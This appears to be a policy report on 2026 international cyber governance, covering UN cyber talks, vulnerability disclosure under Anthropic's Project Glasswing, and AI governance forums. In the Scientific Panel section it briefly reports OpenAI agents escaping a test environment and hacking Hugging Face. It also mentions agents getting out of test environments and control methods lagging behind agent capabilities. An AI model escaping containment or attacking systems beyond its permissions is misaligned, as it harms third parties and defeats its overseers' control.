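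In the debate on threats, the EU, Germany and Thailand were among those who put ransomware first, according to UNIDIR. Others raised attacks on undersea cables, commercial spyware, and governments' use of criminal groups to hide their involvement. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026), reported an official view that the greatest danger is the use of ICT to undermine states' sovereignty and interfere in their internal affairs. Governments worried about ransomware want better defences and police cooperation, while those worried about interference may want control over what their citizens read.

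France, Japan and Brazil were among the states that spoke about AI. UNIDIR's summary is that they see AI as a "force multiplier" that makes existing attackers more effective. On this view, AI automates the search for vulnerabilities, speeds up attacks, and lets criminals produce convincing fraudulent messages and fake recordings in bulk. It also enables attacks by groups that previously lacked the skill or money. These dangers all come from people using AI as a tool, so they fit easily into a forum about how states and criminals behave. Some states still asked the Mechanism not to repeat AI discussions held elsewhere in the UN.

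Smaller and developing countries asked for practical help. The Pacific Islands Forum listed support in managing AI-related cyber risks among its priorities, and Thailand asked the second thematic group to take up AI and security, according to the UN transcript of the closing meeting. The African Group and Brazil wanted that group to begin with a survey of existing training and assistance programmes. By its own account, the EU alone was working on 27 such projects worth €100 million. India has offered to pay for a UN portal that would help countries find assistance.

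### Whether the OEWG could discuss AI

EU Cyber Direct's claim that the OEWG had no mandate on AI is inconsistent with the group's reports. Threats were a standing subject for the group, and its 2025 final report included AI among them. Every member accepted that report, although any of them could have blocked it for going beyond the group's mandate.

The claim is true only in the sense that nobody had assigned AI to the OEWG as a subject of its own. The Mechanism is in much the same position, since UNODA's official description of its thematic groups does not mention AI either. Diplomats can therefore still discuss AI when it bears on ICT security, but they now have a permanent place to do so and thematic groups in which technical experts can brief them.

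### Who gets into the room

Companies, universities and campaign groups can apply to attend the plenary. States blocked 50 of the 92 that applied in the first round. The rules, which UNODA reproduces in full, let in an applicant only if no state objects. A state that objects must tell the chair but need not explain why. The chair then has up to three months to consult informally and try to resolve the objection. Accreditation lasts for the rest of the five-year cycle, and the UN opens a new application window each year.

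This procedure came out of an earlier dispute in the second OEWG. Mráz and Filipová recount that the group could not adopt its programme of work at first because states disagreed about outside participation. Its chair resolved this in 2022 with a compromise that kept the right to object but encouraged states to use it sparingly. The Mechanism's rules contain similar encouragement, which has evidently had little effect.

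Defenders of the objections point out that every state agreed to the procedure, and that it helps keep discussions from becoming politicised. In July, China added the practical argument that countries wanting to hear from outside organisations can meet them separately and adopt whatever advice they find useful, without bringing them into a forum whose conclusions all states must accept.

Critics answer that the excluded organisations include people who run and defend the networks under discussion. Oman, which does not usually side with Western governments on this subject, told the plenary that outside experts can identify threats that governments don't always know about. In a joint statement published by Global Partners Digital (2026), a group of would-be participants protested against an "unprecedented number" of objections. Mráz and Filipová say that states had already kept the vast majority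 of outside organisations out of the first OEWG's formal sessions.

The critics' strongest argument is that objecting states should have to give their reasons. This requirement would leave every state's veto intact, so the objectors would lose little of what they agreed to keep. At present, the chair may have to spend three months addressing a concern that nobody has disclosed to her. López consulted the objecting states before the July session, but EU Cyber Direct reports that none of them changed its position.

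Some outside experts were still heard despite the exclusions. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, and a Kenyan technology group both spoke at the closing meeting. Experts from a pool nominated by states may also brief the thematic groups, so a blocked organisation could still contribute if a friendly government nominates its staff. Some states want the groups to hear a wider range of experts than the plenary does, while others want the same restrictions everywhere.

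### The first thematic group meetings

Both thematic groups were due to meet for the first time in New York from 7 to 11 December 2026. López wrote to states about topics on 31 August, invited nominations for the expert pool in September, and circulated guiding questions on 16 November. The questions are meant to keep delegations focused on specific problems, and states are encouraged, though not obliged, to address them.

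The overall theme is the protection of critical infrastructure, according to *Fostering gender-responsive approaches and human rights at the UN Global Mechanism*, by the Association for Progressive Communications, a digital rights network that planned to attend. South Korea and Germany had both suggested this theme in July. The first group covers emerging threats and the effects of new technology on critical infrastructure, which clearly leaves room for AI. The second covers the basic capacities countries need to protect that infrastructure and carry out the UN framework. Delegates can take part online, which Kiribati had called non-negotiable, though Pacific states also asked the UN to rotate meeting times so that they are not always attending in the middle of the night.

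The groups are informal and cannot make decisions for the Mechanism. New Zealand sees this as an advantage, because officials can discuss a new or complex subject in detail without negotiating a text. Kiribati worried that without a clear route to the plenary, the groups could become "discussions that lead nowhere". Germany proposed that the chair report orally and that states agree any written recommendations by consensus before the next plenary. Brazil also wanted a formal procedure. When the July session closed, López was still consulting states on how the groups' results would reach the 2027 plenary.

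## Cyber resilience bodies and how they handle flaws and incidents

The Global Mechanism meets for a few weeks a year and does not handle incidents. A loose collection of response teams, police networks, software companies and volunteer programmers does that work, and few of them answer to a foreign ministry. They built their procedures when finding a serious software flaw could take a skilled person weeks. AI models now find such flaws in large numbers, and the people who check and fix them have fallen behind.

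### Who does the operational work

A national CERT is usually a government office with engineers on call. It takes reports, shares warnings, works out what attackers did and presses organisations to install fixes. It generally cannot arrest anyone and often cannot give orders to private companies, so it achieves little unless people trust it enough to report flaws and incidents. The UN norm against harming response teams helps protect that trust.

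Teams from different countries meet through FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, which also admits corporate and university teams. FIRST maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, and the Traffic Light Protocol, colour labels that show how widely the recipient of a warning may share it. Politics can disrupt even this technical cooperation, as when FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

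| Body or agreement | What it does | Membership or status |
|---|---|---|
| FIRST | Connects incident response teams and maintains shared standards | About 800 teams in more than 100 countries (2025) |
| CVE Program | Numbers publicly known software flaws | More than 450 organisations that can assign numbers, in about 40 countries (2025) |
| Counter Ransomware Initiative | Coordinates governments' policies on ransomware | 68 members at its 2024 summit |
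| INTERPOL | Passes information between police forces and coordinates operations | 196 member countries |
| Budapest Convention | Requires parties to outlaw certain cybercrimes and help each other obtain electronic evidence | In force since 2004; about 80 parties (2025) |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Does much the same, open to every state | Opened for signature in October 2025; takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification |
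| Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE) | Matches countries that need cyber expertise with those that can supply or fund it | More than 200 members and partners (2025) |

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system lets a researcher in Brazil and a bank in Japan be sure they mean the same flaw. MITRE, an American non-profit, has run it since 1999, mostly with US government money. In April 2025 the contract came within a day of expiring before CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, extended it. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), a policy paper from the American think tank IAPS, reports funding and operational trouble at both the CVE database and the National Vulnerability Database, a NIST service that adds details such as severity scores. Both are used worldwide but depend heavily on one government's budget, which makes them fragile. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA,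 opened its own vulnerability database in May 2025.

Police and prosecutors take over when there is someone to pursue. INTERPOL coordinates national police forces but makes no arrests itself. In an operation it coordinated between June and August 2025, 18 African countries and the United Kingdom arrested 1,209 suspects. The Budapest Convention gives investigators a round-the-clock network for asking another country to preserve data before someone deletes it. Russia and China never joined, and Russia promoted the UN convention as an alternative. Human rights groups fear that governments will use the UN convention's broad evidence-sharing rules against critics. The Counter Ransomware Initiative, which began with a White House meeting in 2021, works on policy more than on cases. In 2023 most of its members declared that institutions under their national governments should not pay ransoms.

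The cybercrime treaties also affect people who look for flaws in good faith. Both require countries to outlaw unauthorised access to computers, and a researcher who tests somebody else's system can look much like a criminal intruder. Both leave the protection of such researchers largely to national law. Where that protection is weak, people who find flaws have good reason not to report them.

A warning doesn't help a country that has nobody to receive it. The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE), which the Netherlands launched in 2015, works on this more basic problem. It helps governments find partners to set up a computer emergency response team (CERT), train investigators or write a national strategy, but it doesn't respond to incidents.

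### One flaw, from discovery to installed patch

By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, had found a serious flaw in wolfSSL, a free, open-source library that programmers build into their products. The library handles encryption on billions of devices. The flaw would let an attacker forge the digital certificates that browsers and devices use to check that they have reached the real site. Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the example of a fake banking site that customers could not tell from the real one.

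Security researchers usually handle such a flaw through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice that one of the UN norms encourages. With Anthropic's findings it works roughly like this:

1. A person checks the finding. Anthropic passes most of the findings it checks to one of six outside security firms, which reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is and write a report. The longest queue is here.
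2. The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maintainers. If nobody can reach them, or if one flaw affects many manufacturers, a CERT often acts as go-between. Reports can sit unread, especially in projects that volunteers run in their spare time.
3. The maintainers write and test a fix. Anthropic's progress report puts the average for its serious findings at two weeks.
4. An authorised organisation, often the software's own maker, assigns a CVE number. The wolfSSL flaw became CVE-2026-5194.
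5. The maintainers release the fix, usually with a public notice. By convention, the finder publishes details 90 days after discovery, or around 45 days after a fix if that comes first.
6. Everyone who uses the software installs the fix.

The last step, getting the fix onto devices, involves the most people and gets the least attention. The wolfSSL project had fixed its flaw by 22 May, but a device with the old version is not protected until its manufacturer builds the new version into its own software and the owner installs the update. Hospitals and utilities often can't take a system offline to do this. In a 2024 survey cited by IAPS, only 15% of 150 organisations patched their industrial control equipment at least monthly. Almost half blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and about as many worried about downtime.

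Attackers also read the public notice. IAPS reports that the average time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours in April 2026. The trend is probably real, but the 2026 figure is biased downward because it covers only flaws that somebody exploited, and flaws disclosed in early 2026 had not yet had time to be exploited late. Even at the 2025 average, a utility that patches every quarter would be far too slow.

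All of this assumes that the finder wants the flaw fixed. IAPS points out that brokers, criminals and governments will often pay more for a serious flaw than an open-source project can. It also describes a Chinese system that sends newly discovered flaws to the state, which may report them to the software's developer or keep them for its own operations.

### Who got access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access to the model so that they could repair important software before other developers had equally capable models. It offered them up to $100 million in free usage. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, the first users were mainly American companies, banks and government agencies, along with the UK's AI Security Institute.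 IAPS criticised the apparent absence of the large manufacturers of industrial control equipment, whose products run power grids and water plants.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, based in more than 15 countries, to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new group included power, water and healthcare organisations, and that most of its members also provide critical infrastructure to other countries. It did not name the countries where the organisations were based. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that a few Indian organisations were among those that gained access, but their names were not disclosed. Most of the UN's 193 members almost certainly had no organisation in the programme.

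Countries outside the programme still benefit when a partner fixes widely used software such as wolfSSL, because the same patch works for them. But they can't use the model on software that matters only to them, such as a national tax system or a locally written hospital database, and foreign partners have little reason to do it for them.

In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national-security grounds. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early partners, including the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, kept access to the older preview. Late in the month the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to Fatimah (2026) in *US allows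 partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*. It lifted the remaining restrictions a few days later, about three weeks after imposing them, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

Anthropic had offered ENISA access, and the two were still negotiating terms in June, including how far the company could see into EU systems. On 1 July the European Commission said that the invitation had not yet led to working access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The agency had therefore probably never been connected, although Constantin describes it as cut off by the American order. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 in September.

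An agency that serves 27 countries therefore waited about three months for a tool that some American banks had used since spring. No rule prohibited this. The World Economic Forum's *Anthropic’s Mythos moment*, an opinion article from April, observed that no global agreement covers who should get such systems. Anthropic chose the users, and its home government could overrule it. Security teams can now apply to use the latest version through a vetting scheme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. This widens access, but the company still decides who gets it.

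### What the project found

In about a month, Anthropic and its first partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release.

Outsiders could check very little of this at first. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details, which he called "a big problem". Anthropic had a reasonable excuse, since publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. For open-source software, it has also partly answered the complaint with a public ledger that contains a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report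 (Anthropic, 2026). The fingerprint reveals nothing about the flaw, but when Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can confirm that they match.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review by the independent research group Epoch AI, separated claims about writing exploits from claims about finding flaws, which much of the publicity had merged. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. It was unsure about the claims on finding flaws. Serious published vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations were 262% above their 2025 level in May, but the project had also brought a surge of spending, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money.

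The experience of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, supports that doubt. Its maintainers had already run several AI scanners over the code. Mythos Preview produced five findings, of which three were wrong, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in discovery lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. That could help maintainers more than a leap in discovery would, because they have to read every report.

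In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told the US Congress that the new models fit the existing trend and should not have surprised anyone. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic and five other AI companies support. The testimony conflicts with Epoch AI's result less than it seems to. Meserole relied mainly on a programming test and earlier discoveries by AI, including about 20 flaws that a Google system found in 2025, while Epoch AI's seven-month figure is about writing exploits.

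### Whether attackers gain more than defenders

Attackers and defenders can both use these models. In *A Mythos moment?*, a July bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), whose views are their own, argue that the costs may still favour attackers. A defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. If AI makes it cheaper to find, attackers could gain even when both sides adopt the technology at the same speed.

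They estimate that a full attack with Mythos Preview would use about 100 million tokens, the small units of text that models process, and cost $5,000 to $10,000. Other leading models would cost about a fifth as much, and some cheap ones only $50 to $100. These are prices per attempt, and a cheap model that usually fails may cost more per successful break-in than an expensive one, so the lowest figures probably overstate how far the cost of a break-in has fallen. Even the highest estimate, however, is small compared with a large ransom.

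Their second argument concerns incentives. When hundreds of banks rely on the same software, a bank that pays to find a flaw in it bears the whole cost but gets a fraction of the benefit, so each may wait for another to do it. Aldasoro and colleagues use this to justify coordinated scanning and sharing the results across borders. This argument is the strongest part of the bulletin because it would hold whether AI helped attackers or defenders more.

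Solid evidence shows that AI also helps defenders. Before Mythos Preview was public, an earlier Claude model found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of all high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025, according to Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*. Aldasoro and colleagues found that Firefox's monthly security fixes rose sixfold after the Mythos announcement. Meserole told Congress that models can also sort security alerts and write rules for detecting new attacks. One bank in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

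The curl result is also encouraging. A program contains a limited number of flaws, so if repeated scanning leaves a new and stronger model with almost nothing to find, defenders who scan first can find nearly all of them before attackers do. Aldasoro and colleagues treat this as an open question, since better models may find kinds of flaws that earlier ones missed and programmers keep adding new code.

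Much of the good news comes from organisations like Mozilla, which controls its own code, employs security engineers and sends updates straight to its users. A regional water company has none of these advantages, runs other people's software and often cannot install a fix when one arrives. Differences between organisations will probably be larger than any overall difference between attackers and defenders, with the worst results for organisations that were already behind.

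### Whether the disclosure system can absorb the reports

Anthropic's dashboard for open-source software shows the strain unusually clearly. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message sent to a security mailing list at the time.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
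| Projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Patches lag behind reports, so the early reports are a fairer test. Even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would have had no known patch more than five months later, well past the usual 90 days. Some of the unpatched reports were surely false alarms, because Anthropic sends many reports without outside checks, sometimes at a maintainer's request. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it. Neither explanation seems to account for most of the gap.

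The reports cover a small part of what the models have found. By November, the models had found 37,966 candidate flaws, of which outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94% of those reviewed. Anthropic says that human checking is the bottleneck and that it has not yet had the capacity to report some confirmed flaws. Reporting them faster would not necessarily help, because maintainers were already receiving many poor AI-written bug reports from other people, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

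Waiting is also risky. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the ledger after about five months and found 18 flaws that somebody had already patched before Anthropic reported them. If maintainers can find a flaw independently, so can an attacker. Garrity has a commercial interest in the subject because he works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but the discrepancies in the ledger were easy to check. The dashboard showed a count of 421 patched flaws at the time, while the ledger listed 202.

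Garrity also compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two categories, while the maintainers put only 51.3% there. Everyone who handles a flaw later uses its severity to decide what to do first, and a CERT with three analysts can't act on a list in which nearly everything is urgent. For such a team, CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are already exploiting is a better guide than a model's severity ratings.

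The system for numbering flaws is under less pressure than one might expect. The CVE Program published roughly 48,000 records in 2025, about a fifth more than in 2024, and Anthropic's open-source findings had added only 230 by November. The number of critical flaws has risen faster. Aldasoro and colleagues count about ten a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day from April to mid-May 2026, though they warn that growth in the software industry and in security research also raises the count. The system would come under more strain if the models' remaining candidates arrived together, since they amount to more than half a year's normal volume.

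Flaws are fixed much faster when the people responsible have the money and authority to fix them. In three weeks, companies using a commercial Anthropic product patched more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched in the whole project. Anthropic attributes this largely to the companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches, and Anthropic is funding help for maintainers through Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project. IAPS recommends that governments pay both the people who find flaws and the people who fix them, as a German programme does, and that they use their purchasing power to demand software with fewer flaws.

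None of these remedies works for old industrial equipment whose manufacturer has stopped issuing updates. IAPS warns that AI will find flaws in such equipment that nobody will ever fix. The operator can only cut the equipment off from outside networks, watch it closely or pay to replace it. A CERT can advise on these options but cannot fund them.

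## What AI governance forums are mandated to do about security

CERTs have to deal with the flaws that AI models find, but they have no say in how companies test, release or protect the models. Governments discuss those questions in separate AI forums. None of these forums can respond to an incident, and so far their work on security has been voluntary. They differ mainly in who attends and in whether they may discuss military uses of AI.

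| Forum | Who takes part | What it produces | What it can do about cyber matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, companies, researchers and campaign groups | A yearly summary by the co-chairs | Discuss the security of civilian AI |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts | A yearly report and shorter briefs | Assess the evidence on civilian AI |
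| Network of national AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Guidance on testing models | Agree how to measure a model's hacking ability |
| AI summits | Governments and companies that the host invites | Declarations and company pledges | Take up whatever the host puts on the agenda |
| G7 Hiroshima process | G7 members, and companies that choose to report | A code of conduct and company reports | Set voluntary expectations for developers |
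| OECD | 38 member countries | Principles, definitions and data | Define and track AI incidents |
| UN exchanges on military AI | UN members and invited experts | Informal discussion | Discuss military uses of AI |
| US-China dialogue and channel | Two governments | Talks and incident messages | Exchange messages about AI incidents, a term still undefined |

### The Global Dialogue's mandate

The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue through resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. Under the resolution, the Dialogue is a place to "share best practices and lessons learned" on seven subjects. The subject closest to cyber security is the development of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems. The others are capacity-building, AI's effects on society, the compatibility of different governance approaches, human rights, human oversight, and open-source software and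 models.

The text does not mention cyberattacks or critical infrastructure. But its list of topics is open-ended, and the co-chairs, two ambassadors, choose each year's main topics, so they could put cyber security on the agenda without a new resolution. Outsiders can also gain admission more easily than at the Global Mechanism.

The main restriction is in the preamble, which limits both the resolution and the activities of the Dialogue and the Panel to "the non-military domain". A June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), said only that the resolution itself focused on non-military AI. By 17 July, states had negotiated a revised United Nations draft that extended the limit to everything the two bodies do. A preamble normally gives background rather than instructions, but a state could still cite it to try to stop a discussion.

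### Why the non-military limit matters

Military and intelligence services carry out many of the cyber operations that governments complain about. The Dialogue can discuss whether a company should release a model that writes exploits, or how hospitals should defend themselves against criminals who have one, but it is not supposed to discuss how a military cyber command uses the same model.

The resolution doesn't define "military". A civilian spy agency that uses AI to steal a trade ministry's emails may have no military purpose, so a delegate could argue that the subject is open for discussion. Governments that prefer not to discuss espionage anywhere would argue the opposite. The distinction is also hard to apply to a real incident, because the victim often doesn't know at first whether the intruder was a criminal gang, a military unit or a company's AI agent that got out of its test environment.

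There is a reasonable case for the limit. Many governments came to the AI talks seeking computing power and training, and a dispute about cyber warfare could easily have taken over a two-day meeting. The UN also has other forums for discussing military uses, including the Global Mechanism. But AI companies and researchers, who know most about how the models behave, find it much harder to get into those forums.

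### The separate UN talks on military AI

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI from its First Committee, which also oversees the cyber talks. The resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), affirms that international law, including the UN Charter and the law of armed conflict, applies throughout the life cycle of AI capabilities.

Governments held the first informal UN exchanges on military AI in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, three weeks before the Global Dialogue met in the same city. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, see a chance that the exchanges will grow into a single forum that replaces a patchwork of smaller initiatives, though they don't expect this to be easy because the great powers are reluctant to write norms together. If such a forum emerges, a military's use of an AI agent to break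 into a power grid could come up there, at the Global Mechanism, or at both.

### The first session in Geneva

According to CADE, more than 3,000 people attended the Dialogue's first session on 6 and 7 July 2026, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, gives figures of 4,200 participants and nearly 170 states. The organisers grouped the resolution's subjects into four themes, one of which covered both security and the compatibility of national approaches.

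Governments said little about security between states. An EJIL: Talk! review of their statements found very little about which forum should keep AI development from becoming a risk to peace. The recurring theme was access to the technology. The resolution gives the Dialogue the aims of supporting development and closing digital divides, and delegates were speaking to that mandate, so their statements don't prove that governments are indifferent to security.

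The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). They saw views starting to converge in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI can help development if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity.
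- Closing the divides in computing power, data and skills will take sustained investment.
- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The four items on the list do not include security, and the closest is a general mention of risks. The omission could matter because, under the resolution, the next co-chairs are to take the summary into account.

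The leaders of the security theme went much further in their own names. Paula Bogantes Zamora is Costa Rica's science and technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Bogantes Zamora and Finlay (2026) want developers to release new systems only after independent testing against agreed thresholds. They also want developers to publish their safety protocols, and incidents to be monitored and reported after release.

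They ask the UN to build a common safety baseline from existing documents, including the OECD, G7 and Seoul summit texts. Their list leaves out the UN cyber norms, which is surprising from a minister whose country declared a national emergency over ransomware in 2022. The omission suggests that even people with good reason to connect AI governance and cyber norms still think of them separately.

Campaign groups also wanted more on security. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions called for AI that is secure by design and for countries to move towards shared frameworks for incident reporting. They also complained that they had few chances to talk directly with governments, so the Dialogue's openness is limited in practice.

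### The Scientific Panel

The Panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The UN General Assembly asks them for one report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel reviews existing research. Its mandate does not let it demand a company's logs or inspect a model, so on cyber matters it depends on what companies and outside testers publish.

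The Panel's preliminary report, presented in Geneva, covers security as part of one of its seven subject areas. It finds that the software tasks AI agents can handle are doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. The Panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies. According to Brookings, they argued that recommendations would politicise the Panel's evidence.

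The Panel has since shown that its mandate allows it to address cyber incidents. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the Panel described in September 2026 how AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The subject fell within the non-military limit because the agents belonged to a company. If a military's agents had done this, the Panel would have had to omit the incident or first debate the limit.

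### The plan for New York

The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis became the Dialogue's co-chairs on 16 October. López, who chairs the Global Mechanism, therefore no longer co-chairs the Dialogue, and the two forums have lost their most direct personal link.

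The new co-chairs have a harder job than López and Tammsaar, who could write their own summary. The resolution requires the new pair to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. If governments accept AI security as a priority area, the Dialogue will have its first agreed text on the subject. Agreement will be difficult because views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as the first co-chairs noted.

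The result will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that led to the Dialogue. Brookings places this review in May 2027, alongside the New York session. The Center on International Cooperation says September 2027, which fits the resolution better because the resolution assigns the review to the Assembly session that opens that month.

The General Assembly may also use the review to decide whether the Dialogue and the Panel continue on their present terms. Participants in a discussion summarised by Brookings noted that the Dialogue currently has a mandate to meet only once more. The resolution calls for annual meetings but names locations only for 2026 and 2027. Cyber officials who want a lasting arrangement with the Dialogue can't yet be sure that it will exist in 2028.

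### The network of national AI institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test AI models, and these probably know more about the models' hacking ability than any UN body does. Ten of them belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name after a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, where the United Kingdom became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

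The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and Russia, which are central to the UN cyber talks, are not members.

The network met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time it completed its first guidance document. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which tells outside testers how to choose tests, how to get a model's best performance, and how to record results so that others can compare them. These details matter in cyber work because two institutes that give the same model different tools, or a different number of attempts, could easily disagree about whether it can break into a computer network. The network of institutes plans to focus on AI agents next.

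Canada's institute has worked on a problem familiar to incident responders: how to share information without helping attackers. It argued that testers should be as open as possible about their methods but withhold sensitive material, including cyber datasets and ways to defeat a model's safeguards.

The UN's non-military limit doesn't apply to the network, so its members can discuss cyber capabilities more flexibly. But each institute can share only what its government lets it see and pass on. The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, has testing agreements with five leading AI developers.

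In June 2026, however, President Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. Brookings reports that the order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA in the lead and left NIST a consultative role. The officials who attend the network's meetings may therefore lack the most sensitive information. NIST (2026) also says CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there.

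### The AI summits, the G7 and the OECD

Governments have held AI summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea, France and India. Each host invites the participants and sets the agenda, so attention to cyber security varies between summits. The most useful result for cyber security is probably the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading developers signed at the Seoul summit in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders and to encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities. The commitments themselves give governments no power to enforce them.

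The G7 launched its Hiroshima process in 2023. The resulting code of conduct asks developers of advanced AI to assess whether their systems could help attackers find and exploit software flaws, to secure model weights, and to share information about incidents. Companies can use the OECD's reporting framework to describe how they follow the code.

An update to that framework came out in May 2026, but the G7 leaders did not mention the process in the texts of their June summit at Évian, according to Brookings. They did discuss supply chain security and sharing information about incidents, so the subject still interests the G7, even if the process has lost some political attention.

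The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, is unusual in having worked on both AI and software vulnerabilities. Its 2019 AI Principles call for AI systems to be robust and secure. In 2022 its members adopted a recommendation on how governments should treat vulnerabilities, and in 2024 it published a definition of an AI incident that includes disruption to critical infrastructure.

Bengio asked the UN Security Council in September 2026 for a common definition of AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The OECD's definition could be a starting point. But China, Russia and most developing countries are not OECD members and had no vote on it, so they may not want to adopt it unchanged.

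### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a US-China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day, in almost the same words, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

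The American text calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for it. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese text says "AI".

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other. The announced wording also does not specify who would answer, how quickly, or whether the channel covers military AI.

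Before the summit, officials had proposed that the US and China notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). If the governments keep that threshold, they might not have to notify each other when an agent breaks into a single hospital. Experts told Lim and Kok that cyber security is one area where the two rivals could cooperate, because both are vulnerable.

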